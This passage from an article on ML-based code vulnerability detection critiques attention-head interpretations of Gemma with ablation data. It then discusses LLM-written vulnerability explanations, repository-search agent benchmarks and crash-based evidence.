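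The five highest-ranked heads all had negative scores, between −0.41 and −0.49. Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that these heads are "safety detectors", which respond to things like bounds checks, and that the model classifies code as vulnerable when the heads don't respond.

Function length could produce the same scores. Evenly spread attention has an entropy of 3.7 over 40 tokens and 6.0 over 400, so a difference in length alone could shift the score by more than 1. Among the PrimeVul functions used for ANVIL, the vulnerable ones were more than three times as long as the safe ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues do not report a correction for length.

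Their interventions are more informative. They started from functions that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy was 100% before any change:

| Disabled part | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Head 2 of the first layer | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
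| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |

They number layers from zero, so layer 7 is the eighth. The head in the first row is fifth in their ranking and the only one of the five for which they report a result. With this head disabled, the model missed 38.5% of the vulnerable functions it had caught before, while 95.1% of the safe functions remained correctly classified. Disabling a safety detector should make the model call more code vulnerable, so this result suggests that the head instead supplies evidence of vulnerability, or information that later layers need to recognise it.

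Most of the other rows also suggest that Gemma answers "safe" by default. The percentages in the table are consistent with 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those are all the functions that Gemma classified correctly, it identified only 35% of all the vulnerable functions but 94% of all the safe ones.

The experiment does show that a single first-layer head can affect the verdict, which gives some support to LineVul's use of the first layer. But the head's importance became clear only when Al Atiiq and colleagues disabled it, and the difference in its attention between safe and vulnerable code suggested the wrong role. They also report no results for disabling randomly chosen heads or neurons, so it is uncertain how unusual the effects of disabling these ones are. The same intervention would be easy to run on LineVul's 144 heads.

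### Written reports from large models

Developers increasingly use language models that describe vulnerabilities in words, and agents that search whole repositories for them. According to *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has reported that current models without specialised tools find serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested software.

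*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) concludes that current systems still have difficulty locating vulnerabilities when they have to search an entire repository. Each of its 500 tasks, drawn from 290 real repositories, gives an agent a repository and a description of a type of weakness, but no file name, security advisory or fix. *Antares* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models of up to 3 billion parameters for this task, rewarding them for finding the right files. Files are much coarser than the lines LineVul tries to find, but the agent has to search the whole repository for them.

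A model's description of code can be accurate even when its verdict is wrong. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to describe seven aspects of a function, such as its memory accesses and data flow, without judging whether it was vulnerable. Two reviewers rated 97.6% and 99.5% of 210 sampled descriptions fully correct. But GPT-5.4's verdicts on 526 PrimeVul functions were only 68.3% accurate, and accuracy fell to 65.4% when it also received its descriptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote in its description that nothing visible kept an array index within bounds, but called the function safe when it judged the code alone.

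The descriptions did contain useful information. A separate classifier was 67.9% accurate when trained on the code alone and 75.5% accurate when trained on the code and the descriptions. Descriptions from a smaller model worked almost as well (74.9%), although the reviewers rated only 58% and 66% of them fully correct. An explanation's factual correctness and its effect on a verdict therefore need separate tests. Stronger models have come out since, and a single function often lacks the context needed to judge it, so a newer agent that can read the function's callers might give better verdicts.

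Le and Huynh tested explanations from a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 50 vulnerable functions. Giving the model the line that their system had predicted made its explanations better supported by the code. Adding the predicted type of weakness did not help. Even when the model was given the correct line and type, its explanations often included claims that the code did not support.

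An input that triggers the flaw is much stronger evidence than a description. Suppose an agent reports that line 4 of `save_name` can overflow and supplies a 24-character name. A developer can run the program with a memory checker, which stops it when `strcpy` writes past the end of `buf`. This proves that the flaw exists in that build and that the input reaches it, whatever the agent's reasons were. *SWE-Test* relies on the same kind of check. Agents must produce an input that reaches a given branch of a real program, and running the program shows whether they succeeded.

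A crash does not always show which line to repair. In the Libxml2 example, the program crashed on line 31 because of an overflow that began on line 6. The crash shows even less about how the agent found the bug. The agent might have noticed that line 4 has no length check, tried long strings until one worked, or remembered a public report of the same bug. Its written account may accurately describe what it did, but the crash can't confirm this because it would look the same in all three cases.

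We could learn more by repairing the code and asking again. If the agent still reports an overflow in `save_name` after a developer adds the length check, it probably did not rely on the check being missing. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* finds that success at locating a vulnerability does not guarantee recognising that someone has removed it. Das and colleagues had found a similar weakness in LineVul and other small detectors, which kept flagging most repaired functions.

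These models' attention weights are seldom available. Li and colleagues write that attention weights "can be extracted through APIs", but the three models they tested all have parameters that anyone can download. Commercial interfaces generally return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights. The number of weights would also make them hard to handle. Even a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B produces half a billion for 1,000 tokens, and would produce about 5 trillion for an agent that reads 100,000 tokens. Outsiders can still change the code and compare the model's answers, which doesn't require access to its internals.
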